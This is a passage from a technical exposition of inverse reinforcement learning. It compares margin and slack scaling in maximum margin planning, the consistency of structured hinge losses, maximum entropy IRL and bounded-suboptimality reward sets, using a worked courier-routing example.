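The weight on smoothness reaches zero at λ = 1/3. For larger λ, D is the only worst violator and the solution is (0, 1/λ).

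Slack scaling multiplies each advantage by its task loss, so the same calculation gives λw = (p, 4q). The weights stay at (1,1) up to λ = 4/5. They then follow w₁ = (16/λ − 3)/17 and w₂ = (4/λ + 12)/17 until the smoothness weight w₁ reaches zero at λ = 16/3. For larger λ, the solution is (0, 4/λ).

| λ | Margin scaling | Slack scaling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | (1, 4) | (1, 1) |
| 0.2 | (1, 4) | (1, 1) |
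| 0.25 | (0.5, 3.5) | (1, 1) |
| 1/3 | (0, 3) | (1, 1) |
| 0.8 | (0, 1.25) | (1, 1) |
| 2 | (0, 0.5) | (0.29, 0.82) |
| 6 | (0, 0.17) | (0, 0.67) |

λ changes the direction of the reward as well as its length. As λ rises from 1/5 to 1/3, the margin-scaled reward goes from weighting safety four times as heavily as smoothness to giving smoothness no weight, even though nothing about the courier has changed. A short weight vector cannot meet both margins, and the optimiser drops the smaller one first because the loss depends only on the largest violation.

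Slack scaling has the same tendency, but at larger λ. Both losses equal 4 at w = 0, so comparing them at the same λ is reasonable. Slack scaling keeps some weight on smoothness up to a λ sixteen times as large as margin scaling does. Once its weights leave (1,1), the task loss does affect them, and safety gets more weight because violating its margin is penalized four times as heavily.

### The units of the task loss

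Suppose the designer multiplies every task loss by c, for example by counting metres instead of ten-metre cells. Write H for the original margin-scaled loss and substitute w = cu. The new objective is

(λ/2)‖cu‖² + max over y of [cL(y) − c·m(y)] = c[(cλ/2)‖u‖² + H(u)]

where m(y) is now the lead under u. The minimiser is therefore c times the solution of the original problem with regularisation cλ. In the courier's case with λ = 0.1, changing the losses from 1 and 4 to 10 and 40 gives ten times the solution for λ = 1, which is (0,10). A change of units has removed the preference for smooth roads. If the designer also divides λ by 10, the solution is (10,40), which ranks all routes as (1,4) does.

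Under slack scaling, multiplying the task loss by c multiplies the whole hinge loss by c. This has the same effect on the solution as dividing the regularisation parameter λ by c, so multiplying λ by c restores the original weights. Tsochantaridis and colleagues count this invariance as an advantage of slack scaling, and they warn that margin scaling requires more careful calibration of the task loss against the features.

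The disadvantage matters less for a planner, because adjusting λ restores the ranking of paths under either rule. The size of the reward matters when someone adds it to another reward, such as a fuel cost in known units, or reads it as a measure of how strongly the expert cares. That size comes from the units of the task loss under margin scaling and from the fixed margin of 1 under slack scaling. The margin of 1 is just as arbitrary as the units, and a margin of 10 would make the courier's weights (10,10).

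### An alternative that hides the others

Tsochantaridis and colleagues also object that margin scaling can let an alternative dominate the loss merely because its task loss is large, even if nobody would confuse it with the right answer. Sarawagi and Gupta (2008) describe the consequence in *Accurate Max-Margin Training for Structured Output Spaces*. Each demonstration has a single slack, so once one difficult alternative has raised it, improving the expert's lead over any other alternative does not reduce it.

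Suppose the courier's map also has a parallel route T with the same features as E, (1,1), and the designer gives it a task loss of 3 because it uses different cells. T and E receive the same reward under any weights, so the margin-scaled loss is max(3, 1 − w₁, 4 − w₂) and cannot fall below 3. The shortest weight vector that reaches 3 is (0,1), which gives smoothness no weight, although the expert's choice of E over B is as clear as before. If T has a task loss of 4, the zero reward minimises the loss.

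Slack scaling has the same problem. Its loss is max(3, 1 − w₁, 4(1 − w₂)), and the shortest minimiser is (0, 0.25). The two rules differ more when the expert's reward already exceeds the dominant alternative's by at least one, because that alternative then adds nothing to the slack-scaled loss.

### Why a planner can maximise a sum but not a product

Maximum margin planning is fast because an ordinary planner can find the worst violator once the task loss L(y) is added to the reward. This is harder with slack scaling, which multiplies the margin violation by the loss instead of adding the two, as *Fast and Scalable Structural SVM with Slack Rescaling* (Choi, Meshi and Srebro, 2016) explains. Let h(y) = 1 + w·f(y) − w·f_E, the amount by which y violates the unit margin. Up to a constant, margin scaling maximises h(y) + L(y), and slack scaling maximises h(y) × L(y).

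Both h and L are sums over the steps of a path, so h + L is too. Their product contains a term for every pair of steps, so the value of a step depends on the rest of the path. Planners rely on the best way to finish from a cell being the same however the path got there, which is not true for the product. Suppose one finish adds 4 to L and subtracts 1 from h, and another adds 1 to L and leaves h unchanged. For a path that arrives with L = 0 and h = 3, the products are 4 × 2 = 8 and 1 × 3 = 3, so the first finish is better. For a path that arrives with L = 10 and h = 2, the products are 14 × 1 = 14 and 11 × 2 = 22, so the second finish is better.

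When the task loss takes only a few values, Tsochantaridis and colleagues solve the problem exactly by finding the highest-scoring output for each value and then comparing the products. A path planner can do this by adding a running count of the task loss to its state. On a map of 10,000 cells with task losses from 0 to 200, this gives about two million states. Bauer, Görnitz and colleagues developed exact methods for sequence labelling when the loss is, roughly, the number of wrong labels.

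Sarawagi and Gupta instead use the ordinary loss-augmented search, but run it several times with different weights on the task loss. Their method relies on the identity

−ζ/L = min over μ ≥ 0 of [μL − 2√(ζμ)]

whose minimum is at μ = ζ/L². For any fixed μ, the right-hand side is linear in L, so a planner can add μL to the reward as usual. The algorithm searches for the μ that gives the tightest bound and returns the worst violator it met on the way.

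This search can miss the worst violator, however long it runs. For example, suppose three alternatives have (L, h) equal to (0.1, 10), (10, 0.1) and (4.9, 4.9). Their products are 1, 1 and about 24, so the third is by far the worst violator, but a planner that maximises h + μL never returns it. The third alternative scores 4.9(1 + μ), while the other two average 5.05(1 + μ), so at least one of them always scores higher. Sarawagi and Gupta give a similar counterexample, and Choi and colleagues prove that no method that only varies the weight on the task loss can guarantee even an approximate answer.

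Choi and colleagues solve the problem with a more powerful search that can also restrict the ratio of L to h. Their method finds the exact maximum, but it may need up to 2M + 1 runs of the search for M alternatives, and they prove that no method of this kind can guarantee fewer than M. An approximate answer needs far fewer. If the best product is known to be at least a hundredth of the largest L times the largest h, about 184 runs are enough to come within 10% of the maximum. Training would still need that many runs for each demonstration at each step, and a standard A* search cannot enforce the restriction on the ratio, which applies to the whole path.

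Allowing random policies makes the maximisation easier but changes the loss. If y can be any policy, L and h are both linear in its visit frequencies, so log L + log h is concave wherever both are positive, and a convex solver can find the maximum. However, the worst violator may then be a mixture. Under weights (0,1), route B has a slack-scaled violation of 1 and D has none. A courier who takes B two-thirds of the time and D one-third has an average task loss of 2 and trails the expert by 1/3, so the violation is 2 × (1 − 1/3) = 1.33. Under margin scaling, a mixture's violation never exceeds that of its worst component, so allowing mixtures changes nothing. The slack-scaling solutions in the table exclude mixtures.

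No published work appears to have applied slack scaling to inverse reinforcement learning. Ratliff and colleagues (2007) note that subgradient methods would work for it but do not pursue this. The subgradient would be L(y*)[f(y*) − f_E], where y* is the worst violator, so the task loss would affect both the size of each step and the choice of y*. For the courier, with λ = 0.1 and a step size of 1, the first two updates give weights of (0,4) and (1,3.6). Smoothness gets weight after two updates, compared with five under margin scaling.

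### Squared slack and long demonstrations

A designer can also square each hinge loss, as Ratliff and colleagues did in their navigation experiments. The courier's weights meet both margins exactly with linear slack for every λ up to 1/5, but they always fall short with squared slack, because the penalty for a very small violation is almost zero. For λ up to 2/3, the squared-slack solution is (1 − H, 4 − H), where H = 5λ/(2 + 2λ) is the shared violation. At λ = 0.1, this gives (0.77, 3.77).

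Squared slack makes the reward's direction independent of the units of the task loss. If we multiply the task loss by c and write w = cu again, the squared norm and the squared hinge both grow by c², so the minimiser is simply multiplied by c for the same λ. Rescaling the loss therefore cannot change the reward's direction, as it did when (1,4) became (0,10). Squaring requires a hinge loss that is never negative, since squaring a negative value would penalise the expert for leading by more than the required margin.

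Tsochantaridis and colleagues also define squared versions, but they replace L with its square root so that the squared slack still bounds L from above. In the margin-scaled version, this changes the courier's margins from 1 and 4 to 1 and 2. For small λ, the weights are then close to (1,2), whereas Ratliff and colleagues' version gives weights close to (1,4). Two implementations of "margin scaling with squared slack" can therefore produce feature weight ratios that differ by a factor of two.

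Longer demonstrations tend to have larger hinge losses because features and penalties add up along the path. If a path of 200 steps and a path of 20 steps miss their margins by the same amount per step, the longer path has ten times the hinge loss and a hundred times the squared loss. Without a correction, the reward would mostly reflect the longer path. Ratliff and colleagues divide each hinge loss by the length of its demonstration before squaring it, which makes these two paths count equally. The correction has no effect on a reward that meets every margin, because every hinge loss is then zero.

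### Margins proportional to distance in feature space

Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues arrive at a margin from the shape of the cone of rewards that fit the data. They look for the direction inside the cone that makes the largest angle with the nearest of the planes that bound it, one for each alternative y, and they call it the incenter. If the cone has an interior, the incenter is the direction of the solution to

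minimise ‖w‖ subject to m(y) ≥ ‖f(y) − f_E‖ for every y

Dividing both sides of the constraint by ‖f(y) − f_E‖ turns the left-hand side into the distance from w to the plane of y, so the constraint requires every such distance to be at least 1. The shortest w that satisfies the constraints is as far from its nearest plane as any vector of that length can be.

The required lead is thus the distance between the feature vectors, with no separate task loss. Routes B and D are both at distance 1 from E, so the courier's incenter weights are (1,1), the same as with slack scaling. The two methods give different weights if route B becomes three times as rough, with features (−2,1). The lead over B is then 3w₁. Slack scaling still requires a lead of 1 and gives (0.33, 1), and margin scaling with the old task losses gives (0.33, 4). The incenter requires a lead of 3 and still gives (1,1), because B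 differs from E in the same direction as before.

The parallel road T also leaves the solution at (1,1). Its feature distance from E is zero, so E needs no lead over T.

However, the incenter depends on the units of the features. Suppose the designer multiplies the smoothness feature by 10. The expert's lead over B and the required lead both grow tenfold, so the weights are still (1,1), which is equivalent to (10,1) in the old units. A courier with this reward drives along the cliff to avoid a bumpy road. Hard margin scaling with losses of 1 and 4 would divide the smoothness weight by 10 and leave the reward unchanged in this example.

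Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues contrast the incenter with the circumcenter, an earlier proposal that minimises the largest angle to any reward in the cone. The circumcenter is robust to the worst possible true reward, while the incenter is robust to changes in the data, since each plane comes from an observed decision. With two features, both are the line that bisects the cone, but with more features they can differ. Even checking the largest angle for one candidate is NP-hard in general, whereas the incenter can be found by solving a convex program.

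There can still be too many constraints to list, and they may conflict. Adding slack gives the augmented suboptimality loss, in which the designer may replace the feature distance with any distance between decisions. The method is equivalent to maximum margin planning if the distance counts the entries in which two decisions differ, the features are linear in the decision, and the penalty is the Euclidean norm.

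The Euclidean feature distance does not suit a planner because it does not add up over steps. Measuring distance by the largest difference in any one feature avoids this problem. The required lead is then the maximum of 2k linear functions, one for each sign of each of the k features. The worst violator is therefore the best result from 2k ordinary planner runs with weights w ± e_j, where e_j has a 1 for feature j and zeros elsewhere. Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues use the same identity for decisions with continuous parts, and their program grows by the same kind of factor.

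### Simulations with known costs

Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues tested these methods on simulated experts whose true costs they knew. In the first test, the expert solved small problems with six yes-or-no variables and four constraints, and always chose an optimal solution. The learner received up to 100 decisions, and the experiment covered ten random cost vectors. The incenter was clearly closer to the true costs than the circumcenter or an arbitrary vector consistent with the decisions, and led to better decisions on new problems. Two refinements that replace round cones with elliptical ones did about as well as the incenter but took 915 and 1,345 seconds, compared with 98 for the incenter.

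The researchers suggest that the successful methods all choose a vector well inside the cone, whereas a circumcenter can lie on its boundary. This is plausible, but the true costs were drawn evenly from a box and every feature had the same scale. A rule that treats all features alike suits such data, and the experiment does not show what happens when the features have different units.

The second test had ten variables and eight constraints. Before each decision, the researchers added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to the expert's true costs, which lay between −1 and 1, so a single cost vector was unlikely to explain all the decisions. The augmented suboptimality loss performed better than the plain suboptimality loss, for which the researchers fixed the largest absolute weight at 1 to rule out all-zero weights. The two took almost the same time, 241 seconds for the augmented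 loss and 230 for the plain one.

This is the closest available test of how much the margin improves the recovered weights, but it does not isolate the margin's effect because the two methods also controlled the size of the weights differently. The noise was small, and each problem had at most 1,024 possible decisions, so the program could list every alternative. In a third test, where decisions were partly continuous, a margin based only on the yes-or-no variables did nearly as well as one based on all the variables and took about a tenth of the time.

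### Effects on prediction

Most comparisons of margins measure predictions instead of weights. In 2007, Ratliff and colleagues trained a model on the handwritten words of Taskar and colleagues with three losses:

- the structured hinge, with a margin equal to the number of wrong letters;
- a hinge with a constant margin of 1 over every wrong word;
- the suboptimality loss, which has no margin.

Each of ten runs used 600 training words and 5,500 test words. The scaled margin generalised noticeably better than the others, with an average error of 0.20. The loss without a margin overfitted very quickly, and the constant margin performed between the two.

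The ranking was the same for wrong letters and for wrong words. A constant margin is designed to reduce wrong words, so training and testing with the same measure can't fully explain the scaled margin's success on wrong words. However, all three losses used the same λ, 1/120,000, which restricts a loss more when it requires larger leads. With a penalty on w, the loss without a margin has its minimum at w = 0. The model presumably still learned something from that loss because so weak a penalty shrinks the weights very slowly.

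The evidence on margin scaling versus slack scaling is mixed. Tsochantaridis and colleagues found the same test error for both, 5.1%, when labelling names in Spanish news. Their explanation is that most of the alternative labellings that shaped the solution had a single wrong label. A single wrong label gives a task loss of 1, and at that value the two methods have the same constraint and the same hinge loss. Their parsing scores were also nearly equal, at 88.5 for slack scaling and 88.4 for margin scaling. The two methods are less likely to coincide in planning, because a path that leaves the demonstrated route usually visits several other cells before it returns.

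Sarawagi and Gupta found larger differences on some data. In labelling the parts of citations, margin scaling mislabelled 12.3% of the words and slack scaling 10.0%. For postal addresses the errors were 17.1% and 15.7%, but for names in English news margin scaling was slightly better, at 2.89% against 2.95%. Their approximate search did about as well as exact slack scaling. They also proposed a method with a separate slack for each position, so that one difficult alternative cannot hide the errors at every other position. This method had the lowest error on all three datasets.

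Their explanation is that margin scaling does harm only when the features tie together more parts of the output than the task loss does. In dependency parsing, which links each word of a sentence to the word it depends on, features and errors both belong to single links, and only the requirement to form a tree connects the links. Margin scaling did as well as their own method on this task, although they could not run slack scaling. Path planning has a similar structure, because rewards and penalties both belong to single steps and only the requirement to form a connected path ties the steps together. If the explanation carries over, margin scaling should lose little accuracy in planning, but parsing accuracy is not evidence of how well either rule recovers the reward weights.

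## Noisy and conflicting demonstrations

Suppose ten couriers are sent to the same address, and four take the smooth, safe route E, three take the bumpy route B, and three take the cliff road D. More trips would give more precise estimates of these shares, but the couriers would still disagree. The training set therefore has several demonstrations of one problem. Each has its own task loss, because a path that differs from one courier's route may match another's. L(y, y′) denotes the task loss of path y when the demonstration is y′.

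A robot that must return a single path cannot match every courier, so the best it can do is return the path with the smallest expected task loss. A loss function is consistent if minimising it on unlimited data also minimises this expected task loss. The structured hinge is not guaranteed to be consistent just because it is never smaller than the task loss of the planned path. Nowak-Vila, Rudi and Bach (2022) warn in *On the Consistency of Max-Margin Losses* that this bound is in general far from tight.

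### Four, three and three

The zero-one loss is 1 for any path other than the demonstrated one. Under this loss, Route E is the best prediction because it is wrong on 60% of trips, while each of the other routes is wrong on 70%.

To find what the structured hinge prefers, suppose the top-scoring route has share q and leads the second route by a, and the second leads the third, which has share r, by b. The hinge loss is at least 1 − a on trips along the top route, 1 + a on trips along the second, and 1 + a + b on trips along the third. The average is therefore at least

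q(1 − a) + (1 − q − r)(1 + a) + r(1 + a + b) = 1 + (1 − 2q)a + rb

Every route has a share below one half, so 1 − 2q is positive whichever route scores highest, and any lead raises the average loss above 1. The minimum is exactly 1, reached when the scores are equal. Since E outscores B by w₁ and D by w₂, equal scores require w = (0, 0). With unlimited data the learner therefore learns the zero reward, and its planner may return any of the three routes. This result is consistent with the convex-hull condition for several demonstrations.

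Now suppose six couriers take E, two take B and two take D. If E leads both other routes by a ≤ 1, the average hinge is 0.6(1 − a) + 0.4(1 + a) = 1 − 0.2a, which falls to 0.8 at a = 1. For larger a, the trips along E contribute nothing and the hinge on the other trips keeps rising. The minimiser is therefore (1, 1), where E leads by 1, and it would be the same if 99% of the couriers took E.

Nowak-Vila and colleagues give a formula for the lowest average hinge that explains the threshold at one half. We pair the trips so that each one serves once as the demonstration and once as the alternative. Each hinge loss is at least the alternative's score plus its task loss, minus the demonstration's score. When we average over the pairs, the scores cancel and only the average task loss remains. The lowest possible average hinge equals the largest average task loss over all such pairings. With shares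 of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, every trip can have a partner on a different route, which gives 1. With six of the ten trips on E, at least two must have partners that are also on E, which gives 0.8.

### Which task losses are safe

The zero-one loss is an especially bad case, but most other losses have the same defect. For more than two outputs and a symmetric task loss, Nowak-Vila and colleagues prove that the structured hinge can be consistent only if the loss is a distance and any three outputs y₁, y₂ and y₃ have some output z that lies between each two of them:

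L(y₁, y₂) = L(y₁, z) + L(z, y₂)

and likewise for the other two pairs. (The output z may be one of the three.) The zero-one loss fails because going from one output to another by way of a third costs 2 instead of 1. The count of wrong letters that Taskar and colleagues used for handwritten words fails for the same reason, since each letter has 26 possible values and a zero-one loss of its own. Squared differences also fail, because they are not distances. Nobody has yet shown whether the condition is sufficient as well as necessary.

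The structured hinge is consistent under a stronger condition, that the outputs are nodes of a tree and the task loss is the distance along its branches. The designer's original losses for the courier fit this condition if E lies between the other two routes, with B at distance 1 on one side, D at distance 4 on the other, and L(B, D) = 5. For the ten couriers who split four, three and three, E has an expected task loss of 0.3 × 1 + 0.3 × 4 = 1.5, compared with 1.9 for B and 3.1 for D. The zero reward now has an average hinge of 4.6, while the weights (1, 4) reduce it to its minimum of 3, so the learner finds E. If the designer had set L(B, D) to 4, the three losses would still form a distance, but no route would lie between the other two, and for some shares minimizing the hinge would give the wrong route.

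Nowak-Vila and colleagues also prove a partial result under much weaker assumptions about the loss. For any loss that is a distance, minimising the structured hinge gives the best prediction whenever one output has a probability of at least one half. This extends a theorem about the zero-one loss that they credit to Yufeng Liu.

### Two losses that repair the hinge

Allowing mixtures of paths does not change the value of the structured hinge, but restricting which mixtures are allowed does. In the restricted-max loss of Nowak-Vila and colleagues, the maximum covers only those mixtures for which the demonstration would itself be a best prediction:

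max over p in P(y_i) of Σ p(y)[w·f(y) + L(y, y_i)] − w·f(y_i)

where p(y) is the share of path y in the mixture and P(y_i) is the set of permitted mixtures. On a trip along E with the zero-one loss, E must have the largest share, so the mixture cannot consist of route B alone.

The max-min loss permits every mixture but changes the penalty. It replaces the task loss measured from the demonstration with the smallest expected task loss that any single prediction z could achieve against the mixture:

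max over p of [Σ p(y) w·f(y) + min over z of Σ p(y) L(z, y)] − w·f(y_i)

Both losses work in the case where the structured hinge fails. With shares of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, moving the weights from (0, 0) to (1, 1) raises the average structured hinge from 1 to 1.2 but lowers the average of each of the other two losses from 0.67 to its minimum of 0.6.

The max-min loss is consistent for every task loss. The restricted-max loss is consistent whenever the structured hinge is, and also whenever a best prediction always has a positive probability. The zero-one loss meets the second condition, but path losses may not. Suppose a direct road has three equal stretches, each with a detour of the same length. Each of three experts takes a different detour and otherwise stays on the road. The direct road differs from each expert's path by one stretch, so its average loss is 1. Each expert's path differs from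 each of the other two by two stretches, so its average loss is 4/3. The direct road is therefore the best prediction, even though no expert drives all of it.

The repairs also take more computation than the structured hinge. The restricted-max loss adds an inequality for every path that might be a better prediction than the demonstration, and Nowak-Vila and colleagues leave open whether any structured problem has a fast way to search the permitted mixtures. For the max-min loss, *Consistent Structured Prediction with Max-Min Margin Markov Networks* (Nowak-Vila, Bach and Rudi, 2020) gives an algorithm that treats the maximum and minimum as a game and solves it by repeated projections onto the set of mixtures. Each training step needs a constant number of projections, and each projection takes at most as much computation as the maximisation in the structured hinge. But an A* planner does not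 compute projections, so a robotics group could not simply reuse its existing planner as Ratliff and colleagues did.

Neither repaired loss remains an upper bound on the task loss. When the scores are equal, both are 0.67 for a trip on which the planner may well be wrong and incur a task loss of 1.

### How far the theorems reach planning

The theorems about the structured hinge assume a symmetric task loss. Ratliff and colleagues suggest a loss that counts the cells in the planner's path that are off the demonstrated path. This loss is asymmetric when path lengths differ. If a 14-cell path and a 10-cell path share two cells, the loss is 12 when the planner takes the longer path and the shorter one was demonstrated, and 8 when the roles are swapped.

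A designer can restore symmetry by also counting the demonstrated cells that the planner's path misses. This count is still additive for paths that visit no cell twice. The penalty map assigns 1 to each cell off the demonstration and −1 to each cell on it. Adding the number of demonstrated cells to the total then makes the demonstration's own loss zero.

Symmetry does not make the hinge consistent, though. With this count, a path z lies between two others only if it contains every cell they share and no cell that both avoid. To lie between each pair of three paths, z must therefore consist of exactly the cells that at least two of them visit. If the three paths meet only at the start and the goal, z contains only those two cells, which form a path only if they are adjacent. The necessary condition therefore fails on any map with three such paths between a non-adjacent start and goal, which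 includes most open terrain.

The partial result still applies to this count, because the count is a distance, but few long paths reach a probability of one half. A driver who takes the usual turn at each junction with 90% probability follows the whole usual route through six junctions 53% of the time, and through seven junctions only 48% of the time. Nowak-Vila and colleagues make the same point about structured outputs in general, where there are so many possible outputs that a single one rarely has more than half of the probability.

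The theorems also assume unrestricted scores, meaning that the learner can give any score to each path in each situation. A linear reward with a few shared features cannot do this. For example, if every expert takes the road with features (0.5, 0.5), halfway between B and D, that road has a probability of 1 and easily meets the condition for partial consistency, but no weights rank it strictly first. Even unlimited data would not help, because a linear reward cannot produce the scores that the theorem requires.

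The max-min loss does not require symmetry, so it suits path losses better, but its guarantee also requires a learner that can produce any reward map for any terrain. Flexible non-linear rewards come closer to meeting this requirement than a few weights do. None of these theorems guarantees the best prediction for the linear rewards in maximum margin planning. A failure such as the four, three and three split can still occur, since the courier's two weights are enough to express every possible set of leads.

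### Maximum entropy and graded rewards

Instead of repairing the margin, one can model the disagreement. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, look for a probability distribution over paths that matches the experts' average features. Many distributions do, so they choose the one with the highest entropy, which has no preference among paths beyond what the match requires. When actions have certain outcomes, it has the form

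P(y) = exp(w·f(y)) / Σ exp(w·f(y′))

where the sum is over all paths y′. Paths with equal rewards are equally likely, and the probability rises exponentially with the reward. Fitting w by maximum likelihood means minimising

log Σ exp(w·f(y)) − w·f_E

with f_E now the average over all the demonstrations. This is the suboptimality loss with the maximum replaced by a log-sum-exp, a smooth function that exceeds the maximum by at most the logarithm of the number of paths. The change removes the main weakness of the suboptimality loss, since the zero reward no longer wins automatically. The gradient is

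Σ P(y) f(y) − f_E

so at the minimum the model's feature expectations equal the experts'. The structured hinge compares the expert with one worst violator at each step, while this gradient compares the expert with an average over all paths. Zero is the minimiser only if the experts' average features equal the plain average over every path. For the couriers that plain average is (0.67, 0.67), and the four, three and three split gives (0.7, 0.7), so the learned reward differs slightly from zero.

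For three routes, the fitted weights are the logarithms of the ratios between shares: w₁ = ln(share of E / share of B) and w₂ = ln(share of E / share of D). The table compares them with the weights from the structured hinge as λ approaches zero.

| Shares of E, B and D | Hinge, zero-one loss | Hinge, losses 1, 4 and 5 | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | (0, 0) | (1, 4) | (0.29, 0.29) |
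| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | (1, 1) | (1, 4) | (1.10, 1.10) |
| 1, 0, 0 | (1, 1) | (1, 4) | grows without limit |
| 0.1, 0.45, 0.45 | (0, 0) | (1, 4) | (−1.50, −1.50) |

The entropy weights rise steadily as the couriers agree more. With tree losses, the hinge gives the same weights in every row, so its reward doesn't reflect how strongly the couriers agreed. When the couriers agree completely, the entropy weights need a penalty to stay finite, because a larger lead always makes the data more likely.

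In the last row, E is still the best prediction under the tree losses, with an expected loss of 2.25 against 2.35 for B and 2.65 for D, because it is a compromise between two popular extremes. The hinge ranks E first, but maximum entropy ranks it last because few couriers take it, and a planner that maximises the maximum entropy reward would return B or D. As Nowak-Vila and colleagues point out for conditional random fields, which are related models, the user has to apply the task loss afterwards, by choosing the prediction with the lowest expected loss under the fitted probabilities. This takes an extra computation, but it keeps the designer's losses out of the reward.

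This separation helps in the case of the expert halfway between B and D, for whom unequal margins gave a misleading reward. With the same three roads and any penalty on size, maximum entropy gives the zero reward, which is uninformative but not misleading.

### The dispute over margins

Ziebart and colleagues object that maximum margin planning has significant drawbacks when no single reward makes the demonstrated behaviour both optimal and clearly better than every alternative. They expect this to happen often, because people act imperfectly and respond to things the planner's model leaves out. In an extended abstract with the same title, Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey also state that their method is more robust to noise than maximum margin planning.

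Ratliff and colleagues reply that maximum margin planning never assumed a true reward. They compare feature matching to generative learning, which models how the data arose, and their own method to discriminative learning, which optimizes only for correct output. On this view, the decision process structures the output and supplies a class of experts to compete with. In their 2009 paper, they accept that maximum entropy resolves the ambiguity in feature matching.

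The method does not promise to recover the true reward, which is an adequate reply if the objection concerns the reward but a weaker one if it concerns the path. Consistency is defined by the task loss alone, and the task loss is exactly what Ratliff and colleagues set out to reduce. With a zero-one loss, the hinge leads the planner to score a route that 40% of couriers take and two routes that 30% each take equally.

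Ziebart and colleagues tested the two methods on taxi routes in Pittsburgh. They collected over 100,000 miles of GPS data from 25 drivers and modelled the road network with more than 300,000 road segments. Each path had 22 features, such as miles on each type of road and the number of hard left turns. After training on 20% of the usable trips, they predicted the routes of 7,403 others from their origins and destinations.

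| Method | Distance shared with the driver's route | Trips with at least 90% shared |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Noise at each junction | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

In the third method, a driver at each junction picks a turn with a probability that rises exponentially with the value of the best route after it. This method also beat maximum margin planning, which suggests that modelling noise helps on this data even with a different noise model. But the gap is modest, and Ziebart and colleagues do not report which task loss they used for maximum margin planning, whose results depend on that choice. The test also measures predicted routes, so it does not show which method came closer to the drivers' preferences.

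### What the entropy model assumes

Maximum entropy gets its graded rewards from an assumption about how demonstrators make mistakes. Gleave and Toyer (2022) explain in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that it treats suboptimal actions as random, with mistakes less likely the more reward they lose. If most couriers take the cliff road because nobody has told them about E, the inferred reward will wrongly favor cliffs, and data from more trips would only strengthen that error.

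The reward also depends on how the map divides space into paths. Suppose the map shows route B as two parallel lanes with identical features, and 30% of the couriers still take B in total. The model must give each lane 15%, so the weight on smoothness, w₁, rises from 0.29 to ln(0.4/0.15) = 0.98, although no courier has changed route. The junction model has a similar problem. In an example from Ziebart and colleagues, it gives three equally good paths probabilities of 50%, 25% and 25% because two of them share their first turn.

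Random outcomes need further care. Ziebart and colleagues' formula for such environments is an approximation, which assumes that chance has a limited effect on behaviour. Gleave and Toyer show that maximising the entropy of whole paths favours actions with uncertain and possibly risky outcomes, since chance events add entropy too. The later method of maximum causal entropy counts only the randomness in the agent's own choices. It leads to a recursion called soft value iteration:

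Q(s,a) = w·φ(s,a) + γ Σ p(s′|s,a) V(s′)

V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s,a)

where the sum in the second line is over actions. Ordinary value iteration takes the maximum over actions there. The agent chooses action a with probability exp(Q(s,a) − V(s)). Each gradient step still requires solving a planning problem, but one that adds up all the ways to continue, so a search that stops at the first optimal path is not enough. For speed, Ziebart and colleagues limited their taxi model to a smaller class of reasonably good paths.

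### Keeping every compatible reward

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) keep a whole set of rewards instead of using a margin or an entropy model to pick one. For each demonstrator k, the user declares a bound ε_k on how far that person's behaviour falls short of optimal. The suboptimality loss then acts as a constraint, and a reward stays in the set if each demonstrator k's loss under it is at most ε_k. Kim and colleagues also require the rewards to be non-negative and to sum to 1 over all states and actions, which gives the bounds a fixed scale and excludes the zero reward.

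The same idea works on the courier's weights if they are non-negative and sum to 1. A courier who always takes B loses w₁ compared with E, and one who always takes D loses w₂. If the user declares a bound of 0.6 for both, w₁ must lie between 0.4 and 0.6. Although neither courier takes the best route, together they exclude every reward that puts almost no weight on smoothness or on safety. If the bounds are 0.2 for the first courier and 0.9 for the second, w₁ lies between 0.1 and 0.2, and B must be better than D when roadworks close E. If both bounds are 0.4, no reward satisfies them. The result depends heavily on the declared bounds, just as the hinge depends on the task loss, but the user can see when the bounds conflict.

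Adding a demonstrator never enlarges the set of rewards. Kim and colleagues prove that it shrinks the set exactly when the new demonstrator's declared bound is smaller than that demonstrator's largest suboptimality under any reward still in the set. They also give two alternative conditions under which the set approaches the set of rewards that make the unseen optimal policy best. One is that some mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost optimally and has small declared bounds. The other needs no good demonstrator, but every seriously wrong reward must violate at least one demonstrator's constraint, as extreme weights violate those of the couriers on B and D. Both conditions assume the declared bounds are true. If the user does not know true bounds, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while watching validation performance.

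Trivial rewards are still a problem because a constant reward satisfies any bounds. To obtain a single useful reward, Kim and colleagues choose the reward in the set that gives the demonstrators the largest average lead over a baseline policy known to be much worse. This lead is another margin, but it compares the demonstrators with one bad policy instead of every alternative, so imperfect demonstrators can satisfy it.

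They tested the method on a 20 × 20 grid with 20 portals, where each demonstrator knew how to use only one portal and otherwise walked. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the suboptimality of the truly optimal policy under the learned reward fell from 0.389 to 0.043. For a maximum entropy method, it fell only from 0.564 to 0.550. In a second test, five demonstrators each knew one of five arithmetic tools, and a small language model learned to score their answers. With their method, the model ranked the optimal answer above a nearly optimal one 70% of the time on average. With maximum entropy, it did so 32% of the time, which is worse than the 50% expected from a constant reward.

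The entropy model assumes random mistakes, but these demonstrators make the same mistakes every time, so the tests show the model at its weakest. Couriers who know all the roads and sometimes choose carelessly would fit that assumption much better. Neither test included a max-margin method.

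## Generalisation and regret bounds

Designers also need to know what a limited number of demonstrations can guarantee. Researchers have proved bounds on three quantities: the value of the learned policy under the expert's true reward, the task loss of planned paths on new problems, and the probability that the recovered reward makes the expert's policy optimal. A good bound on one may not limit the others.

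### How many demonstrations feature matching needs

Abbeel and Ng's algorithm compares policies with f_E, which in practice is an average over m recorded paths. Abbeel and Ng prove that, with k features between 0 and 1,

m ≥ 2k/(ε(1−γ))² × log(2k/δ)

paths are enough. With probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm then finds a policy whose value is at most ε below the expert's. This holds for every true reward whose absolute weights add up to at most 1.

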